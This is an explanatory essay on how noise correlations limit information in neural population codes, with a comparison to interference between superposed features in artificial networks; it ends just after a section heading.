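# Information-limiting noise correlations and interference between superposed features

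## How do many neurons carry information about one variable, and what is superposition?

A population code represents a variable, such as the orientation of an edge, the direction of the wind or the speed of a moving target, through the joint activity of many neurons. Each neuron's response varies from one occasion to the next even when the variable stays the same, and neuroscientists treat that variation as noise. Much of this noise averages out over a large population, but shared fluctuations that match the pattern a real change in the variable would produce do not. As more neurons are added, the information they carry about the variable therefore levels off.

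Artificial neural networks have a problem that looks similar. They appear to store more features (properties of the input, such as "mentions a dog") than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. Any procedure that reads off one feature then picks up contributions from others, called interference. The same input produces the same interference every time, unlike ordinary noise, but it is still an unwanted fluctuation in the readout of one feature. Interference might limit information as information-limiting noise correlations do, but no paper seems to have compared the two directly.

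Some philosophical theories hold that what a state is about depends on the information it carries. On these theories, if the activity that goes with one feature also varies with twenty others, it might be about that one feature imprecisely, about several things at once, or about nothing definite.

### Tuning curves, noise and the signal direction

Crickets sense the air current that a nearby predator stirs up, and four neurons carry the direction of that current. *Inference and Computation with Population Codes* (Pouget, Dayan and Zemel, 2003) describes how each neuron has a preferred wind direction (roughly 45°, 135°, 225° or 315°) at which it fires fastest, at about 40 spikes per second. Its rate falls off as the cosine of the angle away from that direction and reaches zero at 90°. This relation between a variable and a neuron's mean activity is called the neuron's tuning curve. For a wind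 from 70°, the curves give about 36 spikes per second in the first neuron, 17 in the second and none in the other two. The first neuron alone could not distinguish 70° from 20°, because both are 25° from its preferred direction, but the second neuron fires for 70° and not for 20°. Even with noise, four neurons are enough to estimate the wind direction to within a few degrees.

The mean responses of N neurons at a given value of a variable s form a list, f(s). The activity on a single trial is then r = f(s) + noise. In a common simple model, each neuron's spike count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A neuron with a mean count of 9 therefore has a standard deviation of 3.

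The response r is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. As s changes, the mean response moves along a curve through this space, and the derivative f′(s), called the signal direction, gives the direction and speed of that movement. Each entry of f′(s) is the slope of one neuron's tuning curve. A neuron at the peak of its tuning curve is therefore no use for distinguishing two nearby values of s, because its slope there is zero. The useful neurons are those responding on the flanks of their curves.

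The noise needs a description of its own. Hold s fixed, record many trials, and collect the variances and covariances of the neurons' responses in an N-by-N matrix Σ, the noise covariance. The diagonal holds each neuron's variance and the other entries show how pairs of neurons fluctuate together. Dividing a pair's covariance by their standard deviations gives their noise correlation. Kohn, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2016), in *Correlations and Neuronal Population Information*, put its usual mean value in cortex at 0.01 to 0.2. (Noise correlation is different from signal correlation, which measures how alike two neurons' tuning curves are.)

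### A drawing with two neurons

Averbeck, Latham and Pouget (2006), in *Neural correlations, population coding and computation*, use a drawing to explain the effect of correlated noise. The horizontal axis shows the activity of neuron 1, and the vertical axis shows that of neuron 2. Over many presentations of stimulus A, the responses form a roughly elliptical cloud around their mean. Stimulus B produces a second ellipse. The signal is the difference between the two mean responses. A straight line between the ellipses separates responses classified as A from those classified as B, and every response on the wrong side of it is an error.

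If both neurons respond more strongly to B than to A, B's ellipse lies up and to the right of A's. A positive noise correlation stretches both ellipses along that same diagonal, so they overlap more and errors rise. If B instead raises neuron 1's response and lowers neuron 2's, B's ellipse lies down and to the right of A's. The same positive correlation then makes both ellipses narrower along the line between them, so they overlap less and errors fall. Whether a noise correlation does harm therefore depends on its direction relative to the signal as well as its size.

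### Linear Fisher information and d′

A readout, or decoder, is any procedure that estimates a variable from activity. A linear one takes a weighted sum of the neurons' responses plus a constant. Near a known value s₀ it has the form

ŝ = s₀ + vᵀ(r − f(s₀)),

where v holds the weights. For the estimate to track small changes in s correctly on average, the weights must satisfy vᵀf′ = 1. The variance of the estimate is vᵀΣv. Minimising this variance under the constraint gives weights proportional to Σ⁻¹f′, and the smallest variance comes out as 1/I, where

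I = f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′.

I is the linear Fisher information, which is the inverse variance of the best unbiased local linear estimate, so doubling the information halves the variance.

If each neuron in the two-neuron drawing has a noise variance of 1 and a tuning slope of size 1, the information is 2 when their noise is uncorrelated. With a noise correlation of 0.2, the information falls to 2/1.2 ≈ 1.67 if the slopes have the same sign and rises to 2/0.8 = 2.5 if they have opposite signs.

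Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, write the same quantity in a form that shows why. Any noise covariance breaks up into N independent fluctuations along directions at right angles to one another. If the i-th fluctuation has variance λᵢ and lies at an angle θᵢ to the signal direction, then

I = |f′|² (cos²θ₁/λ₁ + … + cos²θ_N/λ_N).

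Fluctuations at right angles to f′ don't reduce the information, however large they are, because the cosine of their angle with f′ is zero and the best readout gives them no weight. But even a modest fluctuation exactly along f′, with variance λ, limits the information to |f′|²/λ, regardless of the noise in other directions.

Experimenters often measure how well two stimuli can be discriminated rather than the error of an estimate. The usual index is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the two average readouts divided by the readout's standard deviation. For two stimuli a small distance Δs apart, the best linear readout achieves d′ = Δs√I. With Gaussian noise and a neutral criterion, a d′ of 1 gives 69 per cent correct answers and a d′ of 2 gives 84 per cent.

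Linear Fisher information measures only what a linear readout can extract. Full Fisher information measures what any readout could extract, and Kohn and colleagues note that it is much larger for some response distributions. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. A model neuron responds to an edge in proportion to how well the edge matches a template, positively for one contrast and negatively when black and white are swapped. If both contrasts are equally common, the neuron's mean response is the same for every orientation, so its slope is zero and its linear Fisher information about orientation is also zero. The variance of its response still depends on orientation, so squaring the response recovers the information that a linear readout misses.

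### Why more neurons help

When the neurons' noise is independent, the off-diagonal entries of Σ are zero and the formula becomes a sum over neurons of each one's squared slope divided by its variance. N neurons of similar quality carry N times the information of one, so the variance of the estimate shrinks as 1/N and its typical error as 1/√N. This is because, if every neuron contributes to a sum, a change in the stimulus shifts the sum in proportion to N, while independent fluctuations partly cancel and their total grows only as √N.

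As an illustration, if a neuron's mean count changes by 0.2 spikes per degree of orientation, with a standard deviation of 2 spikes, its information about orientation is 0.2²/2² = 0.01 per square degree.

| Independent neurons | Information (per square degree) | Typical error | d′ for stimuli 1° apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 10° | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1° | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1° | 10 |

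An observer using one such neuron to tell apart two edges that differ by a degree would be correct only 52 per cent of the time, while an observer using ten thousand would almost never be wrong. This holds even if the neurons differ. Moosavi and colleagues point out that the squared length of f′ is a sum of non-negative terms, one per neuron, so it grows in proportion to N when neurons are sampled at random from a large population.

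This calculation puts no limit on precision, but it assumes that the noise is independent across neurons, and real neurons share some of their noise. Several forms of shared noise only slow the growth in precision as neurons are added, but differential correlations, the component of the noise that runs along f′, stop it.

### Features as directions

So far there has been one variable and a great many neurons. In a layer of an artificial network the proportions are the other way round, with many variables sharing comparatively few neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the picture that most later work uses. Each feature j has a fixed direction w_j in activation space, and on a given input it has a value a_j, which is often zero. The activity of the layer is the sum

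r = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_M w_M,

with M features and N neurons. A well-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors by which language models represent words. Subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", add the one for "woman", and the result lies close to "queen", as if gender had a direction of its own.

Only the last step, from feature values to activity, has to be a sum. The features themselves can be very complicated functions of the input. There is also no agreed definition of a feature, so any count of a network's features depends partly on the definition chosen. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions without committing to any.

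If a_i increases slightly while everything else stays fixed, the activity moves along w_i. The direction w_i therefore plays the same role for feature i as f′(s) does for a stimulus. However, w_i is the same at every value of the feature, whereas f′(s) usually changes direction as s changes because tuning curves are nonlinear.

A space of N dimensions can contain at most N directions at right angles to one another. When the number of features M is greater than N, some pair of feature directions must overlap, meaning that their inner product w_i·w_j is not zero. For example, the most even arrangement of three features in a plane sets three directions of length 1 at 120° to each other, so every pair has an inner product of −½.

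In high dimensions the overlaps can be much smaller. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a known lower bound, which states that the largest overlap among M directions of length 1 in N dimensions is at least √((M − N)/(N(M − 1))). This approaches 1/√N when M is much larger than N. The paper also gives the example of language models, which have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens (words and pieces of words) in at most a few thousand dimensions. In the four families of open models it analysed, the token vectors do overlap in this way.

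The ratio M/N is the load. For features more abstract than tokens, researchers estimate directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activity vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), the dictionaries for the small language model GPT-2 have about 32,000 entries for 768 dimensions, a load of roughly 43. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) uses 32,768 entries for the 4,096 dimensions of a model that handles images and text, a load of 8, with about 40 entries active at a time. These loads are weaker evidence than the token count because researchers choose the dictionary's size before training it, and the number of features in GPT-2 may be far from the number of entries.

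### Signal plus interference

Apply a linear readout with weights v to the activity r, with the aim of recovering feature i. The result splits in two:

vᵀr = (v·w_i) a_i + Σ_{j≠i} (v·w_j) a_j.

The first term is the signal and the second is the interference. (The summation sign is not the covariance matrix Σ.) The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a third term for any activity that the features do not explain. The simplest choice of weights is v = w_i. With the three directions in the plane, this readout of feature 1 gives a₁ − ½a₂ − ½a₃. If features 1 and 2 both have the value 1 and feature 3 is absent, the readout is ½ instead of the correct value, 1.

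The amount of interference depends on how many features are active together. A rough estimate, which comes from none of these papers, assumes 4,096 dimensions, random feature directions, and 40 active features that each have the value 1. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4096 = 1/64, positive or negative. For any one active feature, the other 39 then add up to interference of about √39/64, or 0.1, a tenth of the signal. If all 32,768 features were active at once, the interference would be nearly three times the signal. This is why Elhage and colleagues stress sparsity, which means that most features are absent from most inputs. A nonlinear readout can also discard small amounts of interference. The estimate of 0.1 is only a first guess, because trained networks do not have random directions and features such as "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together.

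There is a precedent in neuroscience for treating such a sum as noise. Yang and colleagues separate internal noise, which remains when the stimulus is identical in every detail, from variation due to "nuisance" variables, such as the contrast of the edge, which affect the response but are irrelevant to the task. In their scheme, one holds the relevant variable fixed, lets the nuisance variables vary as they do in the world, and measures the spread of responses. The other features in a network fit the description of nuisance variables well. If we hold a_i fixed and run the network on many inputs, its activity still varies, even though the network is deterministic.

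### What counts as superposition

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by two conditions. Every feature in the set must have a direction that overlaps with that of at least one other, and a single readout must recover the value of each feature with a mean squared error of at most a fraction ε of that feature's variance. The second condition is needed because anyone can write down a million directions in a ten-dimensional space, but the activity does not represent a million features if no procedure can recover their values. This condition also makes superposition depend on the inputs, because the error is an average over them, and on which readouts are allowed. The definition includes cases where a few features overlap even though the layer has enough neurons to give each an orthogonal direction. The usual case, and the one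 of interest here, has more features than neurons (M > N), which makes overlap unavoidable.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, but this does not by itself show superposition. Interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and neuroscientists speak of mixed selectivity. A neuron can respond to two features even if their directions don't overlap. For example, suppose two neurons represent two features with w₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and w₂ = (1, −1)/√2. The first neuron's activity is (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and the second's is (a₁ − a₂)/√2, so both neurons respond to both features. But the two directions are at right angles, so adding the two activities and dividing by √2 returns a₁ exactly, with no interference. This is the one-neuron-per-feature code rotated by 45°, and Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, sets it aside as a trivial kind of distributed representation.

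Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, make the corresponding point about brains: quite different sets of tuning curves can produce the same arrangement of response patterns, because a rotation changes what each neuron responds to and leaves the distances between patterns alone. Linear Fisher information does not change either, provided the noise turns with the signal. (A rotation can still make a difference to what a network computes next, since activation functions usually act on each neuron separately.)

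This weakens one common argument for superposition, because mixed selectivity fits a rotated code with no overlap just as well. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) assumes that neural systems use superposition, and cites growing evidence of mixed selectivity in brains and artificial networks as support. Telling superposition from a rotated code requires estimating the feature directions and the angles between them. In the two-feature case, some choice of axes gives each feature its own neuron, but no choice does so for three features in a plane.

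## Which noise correlations cap the information in a large population?

In the middle temporal area, a region of visual cortex that responds to motion, the most sensitive single neurons discriminate moving stimuli almost as well as the whole monkey does. If the neurons' noise were independent, a monkey with thousands of them should do far better than any one neuron. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, investigated whether shared noise could explain this. They recorded pairs of neurons simultaneously during repeated presentations of the same stimulus and found that the two spike counts rose and fell together slightly, with an average noise correlation of 0.12. They calculated that even this weak correlation could greatly reduce the benefit of pooling neurons.

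The reasoning is easiest to follow for a plain average. Suppose each of N neurons has noise variance σ² and every pair has noise correlation c. The variance of their average response is

(σ²/N) · [1 + c(N − 1)],

which approaches cσ² as N grows, not zero. With c = 0.12, averaging 100 neurons reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of 2.8, and averaging infinitely many reduces it by a factor of 2.9. Some researchers concluded that a population of more than about 100 neurons would be no more accurate than one of 100.

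### Differences in tuning

Averaging makes sense if all the neurons respond to the stimulus in the same way, but Abbott and Dayan (1999), in *The Effect of Correlated Variability on the Accuracy of a Population Code*, pointed out that a readout can combine responses in other ways. If it adds the responses of half the neurons, subtracts those of the other half and divides by N, the variance of the result is σ²(1 − c)/N. The shared noise cancels, so a positive correlation reduces the variance. The subtraction is useful only if the two halves respond differently to the stimulus, because otherwise it cancels the signal too.

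For the case where every pair has the same correlation, Abbott and Dayan worked out how much the neurons have to differ. In a large population the linear Fisher information is approximately

I ≈ N(F₁ − F₂) / (σ²(1 − c)),

where F₁ is the mean of the squared tuning slopes and F₂ is the square of the mean slope. F₁ − F₂ is therefore the variance of the slopes across the population. If the slopes vary at all, information keeps growing in proportion to N. It levels off only if they are all the same.

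For example, suppose the earlier neurons all have a slope of 0.2 spikes per degree and a standard deviation of 2 spikes, and c is 0.12. The typical error then stays above about 3.5°, however many neurons there are. If instead half the neurons have a slope of 0.3 and half a slope of 0.1, the mean slope is still 0.2 and all the neurons still respond in the same direction, but with 10,000 of them the typical error falls to 0.19°. The best readout subtracts the average response of the shallow neurons from that of the steep ones, which removes the shared noise and leaves a signal of 0.2 spikes per degree. The correlation still reduces the information in these 10,000 neurons to 23 per cent of what it would be with independent noise, but it no longer caps the information as the population grows.

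Noise correlations in cortex tend to be stronger between neurons with similar preferences, a pattern called limited-range correlation. Kohn and colleagues explain why this pattern seemed more harmful to information than correlations shared equally by all neurons. If neurons whose tuning curves differ only in preferred orientation are arranged by that preference, their responses to one stimulus form a hill centred on the neurons that prefer it. A fluctuation common to all the neurons raises or lowers the whole hill, which does not affect an estimate based on the hill's position, but a fluctuation shared only by neighbours can raise one side and lower the other. The peak then appears to move, as it would if the stimulus had changed, and information saturates.

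Kohn and colleagues credit this result to Abbott and Dayan, whose own conclusion was more qualified. In Abbott and Dayan's model, two neurons that are k places apart in the line have a correlation of ρᵏ. For any fixed ρ below 1, information still grows in proportion to N, although with ρ = 0.9 it is about one-nineteenth of what independent neurons would carry. It saturates only if ρ approaches 1 as neurons are added. The two accounts differ because they make different assumptions about correlation. If the correlation between two neurons depends on how far apart their preferences are, ρ does approach 1, because fitting more neurons into the same range brings the preferences of immediate neighbours closer together, but ρ stays fixed if immediate neighbours have the same correlation whatever the population size.

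In either case, the saturation depends on identical tuning curves, but real neurons have curves of different heights, widths and shapes. Shamir and Sompolinsky (2006), in *Implications of neuronal diversity on population coding*, added this diversity to a population with correlated noise and found that information grew in proportion to the number of cells. When tuning varies irregularly from neuron to neuron, a small change in the stimulus changes their responses in an irregular pattern along the line. Noise that neighbours share varies smoothly along the line, so it cannot reproduce that pattern, and a readout can separate the two.

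The readout has to use the differences between neurons. The population vector, a traditional readout, adds up the neurons' preferred directions, each weighted by how strongly the neuron responds. Shamir and Sompolinsky found that correlated noise severely limits the population vector's accuracy, whereas the best linear readout recovers most of the information. A simple learning rule was enough to find suitable weights.

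### Why the sign of a correlation is a poor guide

The drawing with two neurons suggests that a noise correlation helps if its sign is opposite to that of the pair's signal correlation and hurts if the signs match. Hu, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown (2013), in *The sign rule and beyond*, proved the first half of this rule of thumb for any tuning curves and any number of neurons. If the signs are opposite in every pair, the population always carries more linear Fisher information than it would with independent noise. The second half is certain to hold only when the correlations are very weak, because strong noise correlations can be better than none even when the signs match.

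Noise correlations can reduce or increase the information in a population, even one of only two neurons. Suppose both neurons have a noise variance of 1, and their slopes are 1 and 0.5. If their noise is independent, the information is 1.25. A noise correlation of 0.4 reduces it to 1.01, but a correlation of 0.9 raises it to 1.84. When the noise is almost entirely shared, subtracting one response from the other removes most of it. Half of the steeper neuron's signal remains because the slopes differ.

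Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues (2025), in *Strong, but not Weak, Noise Correlations are Beneficial for Population Coding*, found both effects in a rat's retina. They showed the same retina three films and recorded ganglion cells, the neurons that carry the retina's output. For pairs of nearby cells, they calculated mutual information, which is how much a response reduces uncertainty about the stimulus, before and after shuffling the trials to remove the noise correlations. These correlations were positive and similar in all three films because they came from the retina's wiring. With a flickering checkerboard, the cells' signals were also positively correlated, and the noise correlations generally reduced information. With moving disks, the signal correlations were again positive, but the noise correlations were about as large as the signal correlations and increased information.

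### The fluctuation that no readout can average away

None of these patterns caps the information in a population with diverse tuning. In *Information-limiting correlations*, Moreno-Bote, Beck and colleagues (2014) identified one that does, whatever the tuning curves look like. Kohn and colleagues explain it with a thought experiment. An observer judges the orientation s of an edge, and on each trial the experimenter secretly rotates the edge by a small random angle δ. The neurons respond to s + δ, so the observer's estimate is wrong by δ. Extra neurons do not help, because they all respond to the rotated edge.

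Now keep the edge still and let the neurons' activity fluctuate in the same way. For small δ, f(s + δ) is approximately f(s) + δf′(s), so the response on one trial is

r = f(s) + δf′(s) + n₀,

where n₀ is the rest of the noise, with covariance Σ₀. If δ has mean zero and variance ε and is independent of n₀, the total noise covariance is

Σ = Σ₀ + ε f′f′ᵀ.

The added term gives neurons i and j an extra covariance of ε times the product of their slopes. Moreno-Bote and colleagues call the result differential correlations because the slopes are derivatives.

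The effect on information follows from the condition that a linear readout must satisfy to track small changes in s, vᵀf′ = 1. The variance of such a readout is

vᵀΣv = vᵀΣ₀v + ε(vᵀf′)² = vᵀΣ₀v + ε.

The last term is ε for every possible choice of weights. Any weights that reduced the readout's sensitivity to the fluctuation would reduce its sensitivity to the stimulus by the same factor. The best a readout can do is minimise the first term, whose smallest value is 1/I₀, where I₀ is the information the population would carry without the fluctuation. The smallest possible variance is therefore 1/I₀ + ε, and the information is

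I = 1/(1/I₀ + ε) = I₀/(1 + εI₀).

However large I₀ becomes, I stays below 1/ε.

Suppose, for example, each neuron contributes 0.01 per square degree to I₀, and δ has a standard deviation of 1°, so ε is 1 square degree.

| Neurons | I₀ (per square degree) | I (per square degree) | Typical error without δ | Typical error with δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 1° | 1.41° |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.32° | 1.05° |
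| 10,000 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.1° | 1.005° |

The first hundred neurons provide half the information that the population could carry. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 neurons reduces the typical error by less than 0.05°. For two edges 1° apart, d′ cannot exceed 1, so an observer choosing between them would be right at most 69 per cent of the time.

The earlier cases of saturation fit the same formula. If all neurons have the same slope b, the product of slopes is b² for every pair, so a uniform correlation c is a differential correlation with ε = cσ²/b². In the example with slopes of 0.2, ε is 12 square degrees, and its square root is the 3.5° error that remained however many neurons were added. Limited-range correlations also include a differential component when the tuning curves are identical, as Kohn and colleagues note, because the noise can shift the hill sideways just as a change in the stimulus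 does. Diverse tuning removes the ceiling in these models because it changes f′ but not the noise, so the two no longer match.

A much larger shared fluctuation can be harmless if it changes the population's activity in a different pattern than the stimulus does. Suppose 10,000 neurons each have independent noise with a variance of 4, and half have slopes of +0.2 and half have slopes of −0.2. A shared fluctuation, also with a variance of 4, raises or lowers all of them together. Every pair then has a noise correlation of 0.5, far above the usual average in cortex. But a readout that subtracts one half of the population from the other cancels the fluctuation, so the typical error stays at 0.1°. Replacing this fluctuation with a differential one with ε = 1 reduces the noise correlations to about 0.01 in magnitude but makes the typical error ten times as large.

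This is why Moreno-Bote and colleagues reject the idea that reducing correlations must increase information. In the example, removing the correlation of 0.5 would not increase it. Many real fluctuations would fall between these extremes and lie partly along f′. These can greatly reduce information without capping it. If one of them makes information grow five times more slowly, the population always has 20 per cent of the information of an independent population of the same size. With differential correlations, that percentage keeps falling towards zero as neurons are added.

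### Small in every pair, large in the population

In the last example, the differential fluctuation adds 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 to each neuron's noise variance of 4, or 1 per cent. It can still dominate because it pushes every neuron in the direction of its slope at the same moment. Its variance along f′ is ε|f′|², which is 0.04N. For 10,000 neurons that is 400, a hundred times the variance of the independent noise in the same direction. For ten neurons it is only 0.4 and reduces their information from 0.1 to 0.091 per square degree, which an experimenter could easily miss.

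Measuring the correlations directly is also difficult. The sampling error of a correlation coefficient is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of trials, so distinguishing a correlation of 0.01 from zero in a single pair would take about 40,000 trials. Pooling many pairs reduces this error, but the correlations are then hard to separate from larger ones with a similar pattern. Two neurons with similar tuning usually have slopes of the same sign, and they also tend to share noise for reasons unrelated to f′.

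*A neural basis for the spatial suppression of visual motion perception* (2016) compared each pair of neurons' noise correlation with the product of their tuning-curve slopes. It found a positive relationship, with correlation coefficients of 0.48 in one class of neurons and 0.23 in another. The paper interprets this as a sign of information-limiting correlations. However, ordinary limited-range correlations would also produce a positive relationship, even in a population with no ceiling on its information, so this is weak evidence for information-limiting correlations.

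Simulations based on measured correlations can also miss the limit on information. Kohn and colleagues describe a simulated population with differential correlations, whose information levelled off as neurons were added. They then built an approximate covariance matrix by keeping half of the entries and redrawing the others to follow the same general trend. The information calculated from this matrix showed no sign of levelling off at 3,000 neurons. The approximation was good for typical pairs, but it lost the slight, consistent pattern across millions of pairs that limits the information.

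A more promising approach is to ignore the individual correlations and measure how well a decoder performs as it uses more simultaneously recorded neurons. Moreno-Bote and colleagues found that fairly simple decoders can reveal the effect of differential correlations this way, though Kohn and colleagues warn that this might require recording thousands of neurons at once.

### Are differential correlations the only ones that set a ceiling?

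Moreno-Bote and colleagues went further than showing that differential correlations limit information: they said that only differential correlations do. According to Moosavi and colleagues, writing in 2026, the original proof covered only specific kinds of covariance matrix, so the general claim remained unproved. They supply a proof for an important case, in which the population is fixed and N is the number of neurons sampled from it. (The same paper argues from recordings in mice that real populations may have no ceiling.)

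Their proof starts by adding one neuron to the sample. The information can't fall, because a readout can give the new neuron a weight of zero. The gain is proportional to the square of the difference between the new neuron's actual slope and its predicted slope. We predict the slope by treating the other neurons' response to the stimulus as if it were noise, and using the noise correlations to work out how the new neuron should move with them.

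A neuron can therefore respond strongly to the stimulus and still add no information. Suppose one neuron has a slope of 1, a second has a slope of 0.8, both have a noise variance of 1, and their noise correlation is 0.8. The second neuron's slope equals the slope predicted from the noise correlation, so the pair carries the same information as the first neuron alone. If the second neuron did not respond to the stimulus, its slope of 0 would differ from the predicted 0.8, and the information would rise from 1 to 2.78. The readout could then use the second neuron's activity to estimate part of the first neuron's noise and subtract it.

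Suppose that information keeps rising toward a finite limit I∞ as the sample grows, without ever reaching it. Moosavi and colleagues prove that the noise covariance of every sample then contains a differential component with ε = 1/I∞. The key step is to show that subtracting this component leaves a valid covariance matrix, one in which no combination of neurons has a negative variance. The subtraction does not change the variance of a readout that does not respond to the stimulus. Any other readout can be rescaled so that vᵀf′ = 1. Its variance is then at least 1/I_N, where I_N is the information in the sample. Since I_N is below I∞, this variance is greater than ε, so it stays positive after the subtraction. With only the remaining noise, information would grow without limit. In this case, then, a ceiling on information is equivalent to differential correlations with a fixed ε.

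This result shows that the word "only" is correct for sampled populations. But the same argument shows that any single covariance matrix contains a component of the form ε f′f′ᵀ, provided ε is small enough, so finding one in a single recording is not evidence of a ceiling. There is a ceiling only if the same ε remains as the sample grows. The theorem also doesn't identify a cause. Noise that the neurons inherit from their inputs would create such a component, but other mechanisms might too.

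The equivalence can fail when the population grows, as it might when an animal forms new neurons, because the noise of the existing neurons may then change. Information can then approach its limit from above, which is impossible when neurons are sampled from a fixed population. In an artificial example that is not in the paper, N neurons have slopes of 1 and independent noise, each with variance N²/(N + 1), so every neuron gets noisier as the population grows. The total information is N(N + 1)/N² = 1 + 1/N, which falls from 2 for one neuron to 1.1 for ten and then towards 1. The information has a finite limit even though the neurons have no noise correlations. Subtracting a differential component with ε = 1 would leave the best readout with a negative variance.

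The theorem also does not cover comparisons between an artificial network and one retrained with more neurons, because the retrained network is a new population rather than a larger sample of the old one.

### What happens with Shannon information?

The ceiling of 1/ε applies to linear Fisher information, which concerns only small changes in the stimulus, whereas mutual information covers the whole range of stimuli. Mahuas and colleagues compared the two measures in a model of two neurons with bell-shaped tuning for an angle. Each neuron's noise had an independent component and a differential one. As a baseline, they removed the correlation between the neurons but kept each neuron's variance the same. Differential correlations always reduced Fisher information, and stronger correlations reduced it more. But once the correlations were strong enough, they increased mutual information.

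Differential noise can produce less overlap between responses to different stimuli than uncorrelated noise with the same variances. The mean response follows a curve as the stimulus changes, while differential noise spreads the responses along a straight line tangent to the curve. If the noise is strong and the curve bends sharply, many responses land well away from the curve, where they are less easily confused with responses to other stimuli. This advantage disappears if the two neurons' signals are perfectly correlated, because the curve is then a straight line.

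This finding concerns two neurons and compares correlated noise with equally strong uncorrelated noise, not with the absence of that noise, so it does not show that a large population can avoid the ceiling. It also depends on the fluctuation following the straight line. If the stimulus itself shifts, or the signal shifts before it reaches the population, the mean response instead moves along the curve to f(s + δ), and the responses are the same as those to a slightly different stimulus.

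In that case Shannon information is also limited, although the argument for this is not from these papers. The population responds only to s + δ, so its responses can't carry more information about s than s + δ does. If all orientations across 180° are equally likely and δ is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1°, then s + δ carries about 5.4 bits about s, enough to identify one of roughly 43 equally likely alternatives. Without the shift, the information would grow without limit, by about half a bit each time a large population of independent neurons doubled in size.

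## Does information level off in recorded brains?

Differential correlations are hard to detect in individual pairs of neurons, so most experimenters look for the ceiling on information instead. They record many neurons at once while an animal sees the same few stimuli hundreds of times. They then calculate how much information a decoder can extract from 10 of the neurons, from 100, and so on up to the whole recording. For comparison, they shuffle each neuron's responses to the same stimulus across trials, independently of the other neurons. This preserves each neuron's tuning and variance but removes the correlations between the neurons' fluctuations.

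Information in the shuffled data grows in proportion to the number of neurons, as expected when noise is independent. In the real data it grows more slowly, and researchers disagree about whether it eventually levels off. Most of the evidence comes from the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice, where researchers film thousands of neurons through a microscope, using a fluorescent molecule that brightens when a neuron is active.

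### Plateaus in recordings of up to two thousand neurons

In *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding*, Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues (2020) used a microscope they had built to record 1,031 to 2,191 neurons at once in each of five mice. The mice watched moving gratings tilted 30° left or right of vertical, and the analysis used 217 to 332 trials per grating. That is far too few to measure the noise covariance directly, since 2,000 neurons have about two million distinct variances and covariances. They therefore looked for the five directions in activity space that best separated responses to the two gratings, and decoded the responses within those five dimensions.

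In the shuffled data, (d′)² rose in a straight line as neurons were added. In the real data it levelled off at around 1,000 neurons. The researchers fitted the curve

(d′)² = (d′)²_shuffled / (1 + kn),

where n is the number of neurons and k is a constant that averaged 0.0019 across the mice. This is the saturation formula for differential correlations, with k standing for ε times the information per neuron. With the average k, the fitted curve reaches 66 per cent of its limit at 1,000 neurons and 81 per cent at 2,191. So even for the largest recording, part of the plateau is an extrapolation.

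In every mouse in the study, the largest pattern of shared noise was about ten times as strong as any other, but it lay almost at right angles to the difference between the responses to the two gratings and had almost no effect on decoding. A much weaker pattern, usually the third largest, lined up with that difference and grew in proportion to the number of neurons.

A second group of five mice saw gratings only 12° apart, and d′ approached a limit of about 2.5. That limit means a typical error of at least 4.8°, however many neurons the decoder uses.

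Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, recorded fewer neurons, 273 to 386 at a time, but showed each stimulus at least as many times as there were neurons. This allowed them to estimate information without discarding any directions first. Four mice watched faint gratings drift in one of eight directions, over 16 sessions. The information curves bent but did not level off, and the researchers inferred a ceiling from the bend. They assumed that, without limiting noise, each neuron would add the same amount of information c on average. The information I_N in N neurons then satisfies

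1/I_N = 1/(cN) + 1/I∞,

where I∞ is the ceiling. Plotting 1/I_N against 1/N should give a straight line that meets the vertical axis at 1/I∞, or at zero if there is no ceiling. The points lay almost perfectly on straight lines, which met the axis above zero in every session.

From these lines, Kafashan and colleagues estimated that tens of thousands of neurons, out of the hundreds of thousands in V1, would carry 95 per cent of the information available there. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the recordings, which averaged 329 neurons. If 20,000 neurons carry 95 per cent, then by the same formula 329 would carry only 24 per cent.

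A further experiment with two mice raised the contrast of the gratings from 10 to 25 per cent. In three of the four sessions where this clearly increased the information in the recorded neurons, the estimated ceiling rose as well. A ceiling set by the information arriving from the eye would also rise with contrast. But the estimate could rise even in a population with no true ceiling, if every neuron became more informative.

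There is less evidence from monkeys. Smith and Parker (2021), in *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information*, recorded from two visual areas while monkeys judged depth. Within each area, neurons with similar depth preferences shared more of their fast (20 to 30 millisecond) fluctuations. Ordinary limited-range correlations would also produce this pattern, and the few dozen units recorded per session were too few to test whether information levels off.

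Bartolo and colleagues (2020) recorded 500 to 800 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys that had to look left or right. Le and Wei (2026), in *Split-trial analysis reveals the information capacity of neural population codes*, reanalysed the four sessions. Decoding all the neurons directly gave a d′ of about 7. Le and Wei estimated ceilings between 10 and 13.5, well below the ceilings Bartolo and colleagues had extrapolated. The exact ceiling hardly matters for this task, because an observer with a d′ of 7 would confuse left and right only about once in 4,000 trials.

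### Larger recordings and smaller errors

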